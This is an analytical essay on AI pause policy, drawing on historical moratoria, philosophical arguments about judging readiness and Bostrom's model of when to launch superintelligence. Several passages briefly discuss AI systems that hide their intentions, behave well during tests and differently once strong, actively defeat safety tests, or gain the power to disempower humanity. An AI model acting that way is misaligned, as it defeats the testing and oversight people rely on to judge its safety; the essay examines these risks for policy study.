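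- **Washington Naval Treaty.** It limited the size and guns of warships. Its text kept it in force until at least 31 December 1936, and a party could end it then by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed on the earliest possible date, not quite 15 years after its signature. Finke's statement that Japan gave notice at the end of a "24-year period" is a mistake, and conflicts with his own figure of around 14 years for the minimum term.
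- **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.** The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2002, saying that it needed protection from terrorists and rogue states.
- **New START.** This 2010 treaty capped American and Russian nuclear arsenals for ten years, with one extension of up to five. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

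The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons went the other way. Its text called for a conference 25 years after it took effect to decide whether to extend it, and in 1995 the parties made it permanent. (A state can leave on three months' notice, not the six that Finke gives.)

Two agreements outside Finke's survey do have something like a relaxation condition. The 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty bans mining, and the ban cannot lapse until a binding legal regime exists for deciding whether any mining would be acceptable. Governments had negotiated such a regime by 1988, but it never came into force, and they adopted the ban instead. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, and promised to review the suspension by 1990 based on scientific advice. Its scientists developed a method for setting safe catch limits, which the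 commission accepted in 1994. But members could not agree on inspection, many of them opposed whaling regardless of whale numbers, and the suspension is still in force. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

### Could an AI pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, argued in 2023 that moratoria tend either to end quickly or to become indefinite bans. He cited recombinant DNA, the 2014 gain-of-function pause and a partial American halt on consumer genetic tests in 2013 as moratoria that ended quickly, and above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and heritable gene editing as cases of indefinite bans. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

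He described several ways this could happen. Governments could legislate an indefinite pause or extend a temporary one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium that became part of a complete phase-out. Regulators could also make the rules so strict that they amounted to a ban.

Barnett expects a temporary AI pause to continue by default. If ending it requires proof that a system is safe, developers may be unable to supply that proof for decades, because the system might be hiding its intentions. Computers would also keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could produce a sudden jump in what AI can do. A longer pause would mean a bigger jump, which would make governments more reluctant to end the pause.

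The cases fit his division only roughly.

| Halt | Condition for ending it | Who judged | Duration | What happened to the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Hazards better evaluated, or spread preventable | Researchers at Asilomar | 7 months | Researchers settled for a containment plan |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Yearly renewal if arms talks progressed | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Under 3 years | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
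| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A new policy | US government | 38 months | Met, but a new halt followed in 2025 |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | Safety resolved and broad societal consensus | Summit committees and national lawmakers | Nearly 11 years so far | Safety unmet, consensus dropped, both ignored by He |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Review in the light of scientific advice | Member governments | About 40 years so far | Scientists supplied a method, but governments kept the halt |

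The nuclear testing moratorium was the least orderly of these examples. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. A lasting ban on tests above ground came only with the 1963 treaty, after a year of very heavy testing, and the treaty still allowed underground tests.

A long halt may still be justified. Embryo editing still misses cells and alters the wrong genes, so the safety condition alone gives countries good reason to keep waiting. To show that moratoria outlive their purpose, Barnett would need cases in which a halt continued after people had met its condition. The closest case is whaling, which he does not discuss.

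But his inference gets some support from a comparison of who had to agree to end each halt. The recombinant DNA and gain-of-function halts ended when researchers, or a government that funded them, could meet the condition by their own decision. Ending the halts on whaling and heritable editing would require agreement from people who object to the activity itself. A prohibition on superintelligence that depended on public buy-in would face much the same obstacle, because many Americans already say that nobody should ever build it.

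An AI pause would differ from earlier moratoria in how much people gain by breaking it. Most families lose little by giving up heritable editing, because IVF with embryo testing already lets many couples avoid passing on a serious disorder, and every embryo would inherit one only in very rare cases. Whale meat is a small market. Advanced AI promises military advantage and very large profits, and states have been worse at keeping to restraints when they saw a military advantage in breaking them. The nuclear test halt collapsed in under three years. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Berg warned in 2008 that another Asilomar would be much harder once company scientists dominated a field. On this evidence, an AI pause seems more likely to break early than to last forever.

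Barnett largely accepts that a pause would be hard to maintain. He points out that governments cannot even eliminate tax havens, and that training advanced AI will become cheap enough for many small groups. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, whose effects on institutions and culture could outlast the pause. Supporters of waiting can reply that a halt of five or ten years, while few companies can afford the computers, would need far less policing. But in none of these cases did rival states hold back a militarily valuable technology for decades and then release it because they agreed that a condition had been met.

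## Can the point of readiness be identified in advance?

Sceptics about thresholds think nobody can say in advance where the point of readiness lies, so they doubt that rival states will ever agree that it is time to lift a halt on advanced AI. Five arguments support them: readiness is vague, humanity would be judging itself, the real test cannot be rehearsed, the standard keeps rising, and no event will lead everyone to the same conclusion. These arguments do not all rule out the same things. For instance, an argument that rules out an exact pass mark may still allow a minimum standard.

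### Vagueness

The oldest argument is a version of the sorites paradox, which people usually credit to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so no number of grains makes a heap. To apply this to readiness, imagine a hundred stages of institutional maturity, each barely better than the one before:

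1. A society at stage 1 is not ready for advanced AI.
2. If a society at one stage is not ready, a society at the next stage is not ready either, because the difference is too small to matter.
3. So a society at stage 100 is not ready.

The same reasoning works backwards. If stage 100 is ready, so is stage 99, and so on down to a reckless, foolish society at stage 1. Because the reasoning supports both a permanent ban and an immediate start, it can't justify either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), most theorists of vagueness think the reasoning contains a mistake, though they disagree about where.

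Two philosophical accounts of vagueness lead to practical advice. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On this view, we can know that something is blue only if things of a very slightly different colour are blue too. A treaty body that accepted this view would lift restrictions only if a somewhat less mature society would also have been ready. Supervaluationists hold that a vague statement is true without qualification only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. They would want society to count as ready on every reasonable definition. On both views, people should wait for a clear case instead of looking for the boundary. Some philosophers think that "clear case" is itself vague, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that others regard this further vagueness as an illusion.

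Legislators and doctors often set precise thresholds for vague concepts. A voting age of 18 works well enough, although nobody becomes politically mature on their eighteenth birthday. A body mass index above 30 counts as obese, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the calculation has some borderline cases of its own. If humanity's maturity changes gradually, the risk of building advanced AI presumably does too, so setting the threshold one stage too low would add only a little danger. A threshold also protects against what the philosopher Dorothy Edgington calls the mañana paradox, in which it never matters whether one does an unwelcome task today or tomorrow. Without a threshold, supporters of waiting could always ask for one more year, and developers for one slightly more powerful model.

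The comparison with obesity fails when it comes to evidence. Doctors can see how illness varies with body mass across millions of people, and can move the threshold if they got it wrong. Nobody has similar data on civilisations and advanced AI, so we might set the threshold for readiness at stage 40 when it should be at stage 80. That would be a factual mistake, which a more precise definition of "ready" would not prevent.

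Clear cases of unreadiness are also easier to find than clear cases of readiness. Two nuclear powers racing to build superintelligence, with no contact between their governments, would clearly be unready. People can recognise a heap because they have seen heaps, but nobody has seen a society that was ready for superintelligence. We can only describe one, and our description may leave something out.

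### Judging oneself

A second argument accepts that a line might exist and doubts that the right people would be there to see it:

1. Only humanity can judge whether humanity is wise enough.
2. Recognising wisdom takes wisdom.
3. An unwise society may therefore believe that it is wise, just as a wise one would.
4. So a society's confidence in its own wisdom is poor evidence of it.

Psychology offers some support for this. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that American students who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic ranked at the 12th percentile on average but guessed that they were at about the 62nd. Critics have since attributed part of the effect to statistics, because people at the bottom of a scale have much more room to overestimate themselves than to underestimate themselves.

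The second premise is too strong, though. People can often recognise better judgement than their own from its record, as they can with doctors and AI advisers, provided that somebody keeps the record and the results are visible.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for outsiders to examine the people who make these decisions. A decision-maker would state that she understands enough to decide, and would defend this claim for the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself and the way it has been framed. Examiners would test whether she could explain, reason about, challenge and revise each of these, and use it to make predictions. She would also list what she did not understand and say whether it mattered. Predictions are especially useful because an examiner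 who knows less than she does can still check whether they come true.

The researchers worked through two cases: a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. They devised the tests, but nobody has taken them yet, so we don't know whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from well-prepared answers. The tests also wouldn't show what a person wanted. For example, a minister could understand exactly how dangerous a system was and still approve it for the sake of national glory.

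A good record needs independent people to keep it. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* mentions Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. His findings determined an official limit for safe exposure. Anyone who judged him by his reputation would have trusted that limit, but it was wrong. Industry money supported his laboratory, and for decades few other researchers had the data to contradict him.

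This argument is a good reason not to accept a single verdict from a society's own leading experts, but a much weaker reason to distrust every test. Even rather foolish observers can tell that a government has broken a treaty or turned inspectors away. They can also go by a record of good decisions if those decisions resemble the one that matters, but nobody has made a decision like the one about superintelligence before.

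### No rehearsal

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that is now a standard reference in technology policy. While a technology is young, people could control it fairly easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Leaded petrol fits this pattern quite well. A few doctors warned against it in the 1920s, when hardly any cars depended on it, but they could not prove their case. By the time researchers had shown how much harm it did, refineries and engines worldwide relied on it, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

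With advanced AI, there might be no second chance:

1. Nobody can see how a society handles advanced AI until it has advanced AI.
2. If the society handles it badly enough, nobody will be able to learn from the failure.
3. So the decisive evidence about readiness can't arrive in time to inform the decision.

A moratorium solves only half of Collingridge's dilemma. It keeps the technology at an early stage, when it is easy to control but its effects are still unknown. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a reason to act early despite this ignorance. When harms spread quickly through a complex system, an early measure based on limited information may prevent damage that a later, better-informed measure could not. This helps to justify a halt, but leaves open how anyone would learn enough during the halt to end it.

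The philosopher Joe Carlsmith probably gives the best reply in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He places the critical moment when AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Until then, people are safe because the systems cannot take over, and developers can learn from failures, for example by catching a weaker system that is trying to seize power. After that, people are safe only if the systems choose not to take over.

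Carlsmith also points out that engineers sometimes get very difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in similar conditions where less is at stake. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* applies a similar idea to early AGI. Developers would assume that they might well produce a misaligned model, and would give top priority to building and testing safeguards that let them catch and fix it.

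Societies can have partial rehearsals too. Covid-19 was one for pandemic preparedness, and the published preparedness scores proved a poor guide to performance. An accident with a fairly weak AI system would show whether the company reported it promptly and whether a regulator could make the company stop. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests trying to predict as early as possible which futures a technology might lead to, and which regulations the people living in them would accept.

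Apollo 10 was a good rehearsal for Apollo 11 partly because the Moon's gravity was the same on both flights. An AI system, by contrast, might behave well while it is too weak to win and differently once it is strong enough. It might also actively try to defeat the tests, a possibility Carlsmith considers particularly important. Governments pose a similar problem, since keeping a fairly cheap agreement, like the one on CFCs, doesn't show that they would keep one when cheating could bring lasting military superiority. Earlier trials can mislead even without an opponent, as when the Castle Bravo bomb produced two and a half times the yield its designers expected.

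Rehearsals with weak AI systems are much better at exposing an unready society than at identifying a ready one. A society that mishandles a weak system is unlikely to manage a strong one unless it changes first, but success with a weak system may not carry over to a strong one.

Collingridge would probably have disliked the search for a point of readiness. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that he didn't think his dilemma was insurmountable, and Genus and Stirling complain that many people cite the dilemma while neglecting his remedies. He expected people to make mistakes, so he favoured technologies that let them discover errors quickly and correct them cheaply. He was wary of projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and the American space shuttle. He thought people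 should avoid decisions they could not take incrementally.

On that view, we should ask before each step whether people could undo it. This is easier to judge in advance than whether humanity is wise enough. The test is also strict, because building a system that could disempower everyone would fail it no matter how wise the builders were.

### A moving target

Suppose a society somehow passed a sound test of readiness. The pass might not stay valid for long:

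1. A society needs more wisdom as the power it holds increases.
2. Advanced AI would go on increasing that power after the test.
3. Institutions can deteriorate.
4. So passing at one date does not show that a society will be ready later.

Part of this is what legal scholars call the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) attributes this partly to governments becoming increasingly dysfunctional and unable to adapt. That is a contestable political judgement, but the argument needs only the claim that institutions sometimes decline. Sandberg, who is fairly optimistic about civilisational virtue, likewise says that a civilisation can learn a virtue or turn away from it.

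NASA shows how this can happen even with a good record. After losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, the agency reformed its safety practices and then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. In 2003 Columbia broke up during re-entry. Investigators found that many of the old organisational faults had returned, and that managers had come to regard foam strikes on the shuttle as routine because earlier flights had survived them.

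Even a small yearly risk of decline becomes large over time. If a ready society had an illustrative 3% chance each year of ceasing to be ready, its chance of lasting 20 years without a lapse would be 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. A society that keeps superintelligence will have to stay fit to hold it for much longer than 20 years.

One reply is to repeat the test and make it harder as AI systems improve. Airline pilots must regularly prove their competence again in a simulator, and Anthropic's policy ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. Governments could permit only the next level of capability and refuse to go further until institutions had caught up. Limiting AI's power to what their existing wisdom could handle would be more manageable than trying to find a level of wisdom sufficient for any amount of power.

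This reply works as long as the steps are small and somebody can still withdraw permission. An airline can ground a pilot who fails a test, but a society that failed one ten years after building superintelligence might be unable to shut the system down or delete every copy. Before taking a step that nobody can reverse, people would need reason to think that readiness would last, which a test taken on the day can't provide.

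Changing the standard also gives people who want a lower one a chance to push for it. Anthropic's revisions to its 2023 policy, which Williams and Freund describe, reflected both competition and what the company had learned about testing models. An outsider would often struggle to tell which of these reasons led to a particular change.

### No event will settle it

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no signal would ever make it clear to everyone at once that AGI was near. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Five of the eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke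 was thick enough to make them cough.

In Yudkowsky's explanation, each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw only other people trying to look calm. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, but people leave when they hear an alarm because it creates common knowledge. Everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

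Yudkowsky thought that signs of approaching AGI would always be ambiguous, more like smoke than a fire alarm. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude either that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than they had supposed. The people closest to an invention can also misjudge how soon it will arrive. In 1901, two years before the first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that it was fifty years away. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

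His prediction has held up fairly well on one point and less well on another. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signals, including playing Go, creating art and passing a Turing test. AI systems have since done these things without general agreement that AGI was imminent. But Yudkowsky also expected the fear of looking foolish to last almost until the end. The head of an AI company has now published a long warning about imminent risks, and more than 134,000 people have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Many people evidently feel free to raise the alarm, although they disagree on what to do.

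Yudkowsky was writing about danger, but one can make a parallel argument about readiness:

1. Rivals can end a halt together only if each knows that the others accept the same signal.
2. Every sign of readiness will be open to dispute, and people who want to build will read it differently from people who don't.
3. So no event will create common knowledge that humanity is ready.

Disagreement about whether humanity is ready favours the builders if development continues by default, because nobody receives a signal to stop. If development is halted and can resume only by agreement, disagreement could prolong the halt indefinitely, as it has prolonged the moratorium on commercial whaling.

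The best reply is that people have to install fire alarms too, and children practise responding to them at school. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that a somewhat arbitrary milestone could work in the same way if people had trained themselves to act on it. Yudkowsky had written that if anyone proposed such a milestone, the next person would propose a different one. This is a real difficulty when individuals propose milestones in essays, but governments can agree on one by signing a single text.

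A signal of readiness, however, would be an all-clear, which needs much better evidence than an alarm does, because a false alarm only makes people wait outside for a few minutes, whereas a false all-clear sends them back into a burning building. Governments could fully solve the problem of common knowledge by agreeing on a milestone and reaching it publicly, and still be wrong about whether they were ready.

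### Why failing a test shows more than passing it

The arguments about rehearsal and self-judgement both suggested that people can recognise unreadiness more easily than readiness. A small calculation shows why, using illustrative numbers because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that our society is ready for advanced AI. Suppose also that there is a test, such as whether regulators can find and stop an unauthorised training run within a day. A ready society would pass it 90% of the time, and an unready one 40% of the time. Out of 100 societies like ours, 20 would be ready and 18 of those would pass. Of the 80 unready societies, 32 would pass. So

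P(ready, given a pass) = 18 ÷ (18 + 32) = 36%,

P(ready, given a failure) = 2 ÷ (2 + 48) = 4%.

A society that fails this test is almost certainly unready, but one that passes is probably unready too. This makes it a disqualifying test, which can show that a society is unready but not that it is ready. Failure would prove unreadiness only if a ready society could never fail, but here it comes close to proof.

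A pass would raise an optimist's estimate of the chance that humanity is ready from 60% to about 77%. The person who began at 20% would move to 36%, and the two would still disagree about whether to go ahead. A failure would lower the optimist's estimate to 20%. Both would then think readiness unlikely and could agree to wait.

The asymmetry depends on the test, as the table shows for a starting probability of 20%.

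| Kind of test | Ready societies that pass | Unready societies that pass | Chance of readiness after a pass | Chance of readiness after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 40% | 36% | 4% |
| The same test once people have learned to game it | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| An achievement very rare among unready societies | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |

The last row might describe a test of whether nuclear powers had dismantled their arsenals under inspection. Many ready societies might fail it, but an unready one would almost never pass. If we knew of such a test, passing it would be strong evidence of readiness.

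To learn how often unready societies pass a test of readiness, we would need to observe many societies. Yudkowsky remarks that if we had watched a thousand Earths develop AI, we could learn from statistics which events reliably come before AGI. It is easier to estimate how often ready societies would pass, because this depends largely on what readiness involves. Almost by definition, a society that is fit to hold advanced AI can enforce its own rules about AI. If 99% of ready societies would pass a test of this ability, failing it would reduce the probability of readiness from 20% to about 1%, even if 80% of unready societies also passed.

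Several tests can give stronger evidence than one. If a society passed six tests like the original one, and the results were independent, the probability that it was ready would rise to 97%. But a ready society would pass all six only about 53% of the time, so requiring a perfect score would often delay a ready society. The results would also probably not be independent. A government that had learned to impress inspectors might pass all six for that reason alone, so six passes would be little better evidence of readiness than one.

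Yudkowsky suggests a test that could rule out readiness, which he calls the law of continued failure. A civilisation that is failing massively and obviously today will probably also fail after the next warning. He argues that a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit password will not suddenly become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of those passwords.

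This is a reasonable default assumption, but it is too strong for a law. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people, after years of warnings that air traffic control was inadequate. Within about two years, Congress created a new federal agency to run air traffic control, and American flying eventually became extremely safe. A failed test should therefore count against a society now, but the society should be able to take it again after it has changed.

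### How much of the objection holds

The objection succeeds against the idea of a sharp threshold that would be enough to justify going ahead. The main reason is the lack of a rehearsal, because nobody can find out where the threshold belongs without taking the risk it is meant to control. Even a correct threshold might not remain correct as the systems became more powerful. Vagueness matters least, since people can accept a slightly arbitrary threshold.

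The objection fails against some useful criteria. Governments can refuse to proceed unless there are unannounced inspections, regulators who can stop a training run, and decision-makers who understand what they are approving. None of these requirements depends on anyone recognising perfect wisdom. Critics of waiting therefore can't dismiss readiness as meaningless just because nobody can say exactly where it begins. Meeting every requirement would still not guarantee a society's safety.

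A complete standard of readiness written today would probably fit future systems badly, which is a reason to leave it to a later body. But there is a good case for fixing minimum requirements early. The organisers of the gene-editing summits dropped their demand for societal consensus within three years, while the editing was still unsafe. The pressure to drop an inconvenient condition on AI will be far greater once somebody is close to building a superintelligence.

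Even if humanity passed every minimum test, someone would still have to decide whether to go ahead. If the evidence suggested a 97% chance that humanity was ready, they would have to choose between accepting a 3% chance that it wasn't and waiting for that chance to fall. The choice depends partly on what would be lost by waiting longer.

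## How long is it worth waiting?

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, delaying it means more people die. People who make this argument would decide when to go ahead by comparing how much safer another year of waiting would make superintelligence with the harm done by that year's delay, rather than by asking whether humanity has reached some level of wisdom. They would wait only while the gain in safety was larger than the harm.

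Bostrom makes the most detailed case of this kind in his 2026 paper on timing. He compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, an analogy he prefers to other writers' comparison with Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation she will die of heart disease fairly soon. If she waits, a better surgeon may become available, or she may have a fatal heart attack first.

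### Now or never

His paper takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might be born later.

The simplest version of the argument offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Someone who faced that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

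(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The result does not depend entirely on such long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. But at a 97% risk, the expected 42 years are an average over very different outcomes, with a 3% chance of living 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying today.

The 97% figure also comes from comparing now with never, a choice hardly anyone has to make. A patient who would accept a 97% risk to escape certain death should still refuse the operation today if it will be much safer next year.

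### When to stop waiting

A simplified model shows how long she should hold out. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if people launch at time t, and suppose that safety research makes r fall at a rate k per year. Let m be the background hazard, the yearly rate of death or catastrophe that continues while people postpone advanced AI. Suppose also that life after a successful launch is so much longer or better that the years before it hardly count. The aim is then to maximise the chance of both reaching the launch and surviving it:

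e^(−mt) × (1 − r).

Waiting slightly longer raises the chance of a safe launch at a rate of kr. It also exposes everyone to the background hazard, which costs m(1 − r). The best moment comes when the two are equal:

kr = m(1 − r), so r = m/(k + m).

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and m is 2.5%, which matches an average of 40 more years of life, launch should come when the risk reaches 20%, after about 9 years. If only the survival of humanity matters, and other dangers threaten it at 0.1% a year, launch should come when the risk is about 1%, after about 39 years. The 0.1% figure is close to Toby Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI.

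| Chance of reaching the launch and surviving it | Launch now | Launch after 9 years | Launch after 39 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical person alive today (m = 2.5%) | 50% | 64% | 37% |
| Humanity (m = 0.1%) | 50% | 79% | 95% |

These figures come from simple arithmetic on a simplified model, but they show how two people could agree on every fact about AI and still differ by 30 years about when to launch it. The longer wait is much better for humanity, but worse than launching today for the typical person now alive, who would probably die before the wait ended.

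The rule produces a threshold that depends on how fast the risk is falling as well as how large it is. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, someone maximising the chance that existing people survive would launch immediately at a 50% risk, because those people would die faster than the technology improved. Someone concerned only with humanity's survival would wait about 170 years.

### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

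Bostrom's own model also includes the years before launch, but it gives nearly the same answer for the first case, 9.4 years. The table shows how his result changes with the pace of safety research when the starting risk is 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best time to launch |
|---|---|
| 0% or 1% | Immediately |
| 10% | After 9.4 years |
| 50% | After 3.9 years |
| 90% | After 1.7 years |
| 99% | After about a year |

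When research is very fast, a short wait is enough. When it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk only a little, and many people die before they could benefit. In the simplified model, if m is 2.5% and the risk starts at 50%, waiting much more than nine years is never justified, whatever the pace of research. Longer waits require a higher initial risk. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, Bostrom gets a wait of 35.5 years. If it starts at 99% and research makes no progress, he would never launch.

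He then adds features of ordinary human preferences. Many people care less about more distant benefits. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much, while an early death is as bad as before. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. When the difference in quality is large enough, discounting instead favours an earlier launch, since people want the better life sooner.

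Even an infinitely good future would not justify launching regardless of the risk, because people could still improve their chance of reaching it by waiting. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, his formula puts the highest acceptable risk at about 34%.

Risk aversion lengthens the wait again, to 8.4 years. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, so Bostrom gives each additional year less weight than the last. He takes the degree of caution from research on how people value health and length of life. Leaving discounting aside, a person with 40 years left and that degree of caution would refuse the coin flip if winning gave them 80 years of remaining life, but accept it if winning gave them more than about 102, though many people would surely still refuse. With this degree of caution, he would launch at a risk of 20.6%,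 about twice the level that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

### What does a year of delay cost?

The background hazard of 2.5% is probably too high for the near future. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by 40 years, which assumes that people are equally likely to die at every age, but most deaths come late in life. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of the world's population. Putting 0.76% into the simplified model more than doubles the wait, from about 9 years to nearly 20. That wait is somewhat too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but it suggests that his model overstates the harm of short delays.

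Individuals can also differ widely from the average. A man in his mid-eighties has about a 10% chance of dying each year. By the same formula, he should accept a 50% risk today, while a healthy 20-year-old should wait. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. If a society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice require, its best launch date is also earlier.

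Bostrom disagrees with the argument that people who have already had 70 or 80 years have had a full life and so have less to lose than the young. He thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might remove. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is fairly good evidence that old people value living longer, but it does not show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so. Bostrom grants that many might prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he expects young people's concern for their parents to roughly offset this.

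Ordinary medical research may also lengthen life, without superintelligence. If it cut death rates by 90%, m would fall to 0.25%, and the wait in the simplified model would grow from 9 years to about 30. Bostrom tests the effect of lower death rates, but he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. One reader called this a glaring omission in a paper so concerned with daily deaths. In the same discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but thought progress so far had been slow.

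### A short pause at the end

Safety research may not improve at a steady pace. Before anyone has built AGI, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. So Bostrom assumes that risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the following year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

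The best plan is then usually to pause briefly after AGI becomes possible and before anyone deploys it widely. If AGI is five years away and the risk today is 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If the risk today is 20%, it lasts about four or nine months, depending on how fast safety research goes. If the decision-maker can also speed up AGI development beforehand, it is often best to do so, because the period when safety research is most productive then starts sooner. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this plan of moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before wide deployment.

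His advice follows closely from the schedule he assumes. The pauses in his results cluster at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, exactly when he assumes research slows down. He gives plausible reasons for the order of the phases, but no data on how long they last. If the burst of progress lasted five years instead of one, the best pause would presumably be much longer.

The plan also treats deployment as the dangerous moment. Carlsmith's critical moment, when an AI system first becomes able to overpower humanity, could come earlier, while researchers are still testing it. If it does, building the system quickly to study it is more dangerous than it appears in the model.

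### Acting on evidence

So far the decision-maker has known the exact risk, but in reality nobody does. In Bostrom's most realistic version, the true risk when AGI arrives could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fifth, researchers test the system, and a system with risk r fails with probability r. After each result, they update their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or keep working.

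The best plan here is a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible run of test results. Suppose again that AGI is five years away and safety research has been cutting risk by 10% a year. Without tests, the best fixed pause is 1.5 years, and the average risk at launch is 15.1%. With tests, the average pause is about three years and the risk falls to 11.5%. The average pause would be less than five months for a system that began with a 1% risk and more than five years for one that began with a 99% risk. But in one of his other scenarios, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk at launch, because good results make it reasonable to stop waiting.

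Letting test results determine the length of the wait is probably the most useful idea in the paper for anyone designing a moratorium. A date fixed in advance will be too early if the tests go badly and too late if they go well. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision, which takes a good deal of institutional maturity.

But the model assumes unusually reliable tests. With seven equally likely levels of risk, the average starting estimate of the risk is 50%. A single initial test would lower that to about 20% after a pass and raise it to about 80% after a failure. Such large changes from one test depend on very dangerous systems nearly always failing. A system that recognised the tests and behaved well during them would pass however dangerous it was, and the same policy would then bring its launch forward.

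### If future generations count

The paper sets aside the people who would never be born if humanity became extinct, although Bostrom did more than almost anyone to argue that they matter. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that every year's delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives, but that safety still matters far more than speed. This is because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. On a utilitarian calculation, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

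Bostrom's 2026 paper is therefore less of a reversal than it looks. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of his 2014 book, already includes the claim that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century. He has not repeated the new analysis from the impersonal perspective, and he says this work might never get done.

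Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the accumulating danger from everything else against the one-off danger of launching superintelligence. The 39-year case above follows the same logic. Even here, there is always some launch risk worth taking, because as long as other dangers remain, a civilisation that never launched would eventually fall to one of them.

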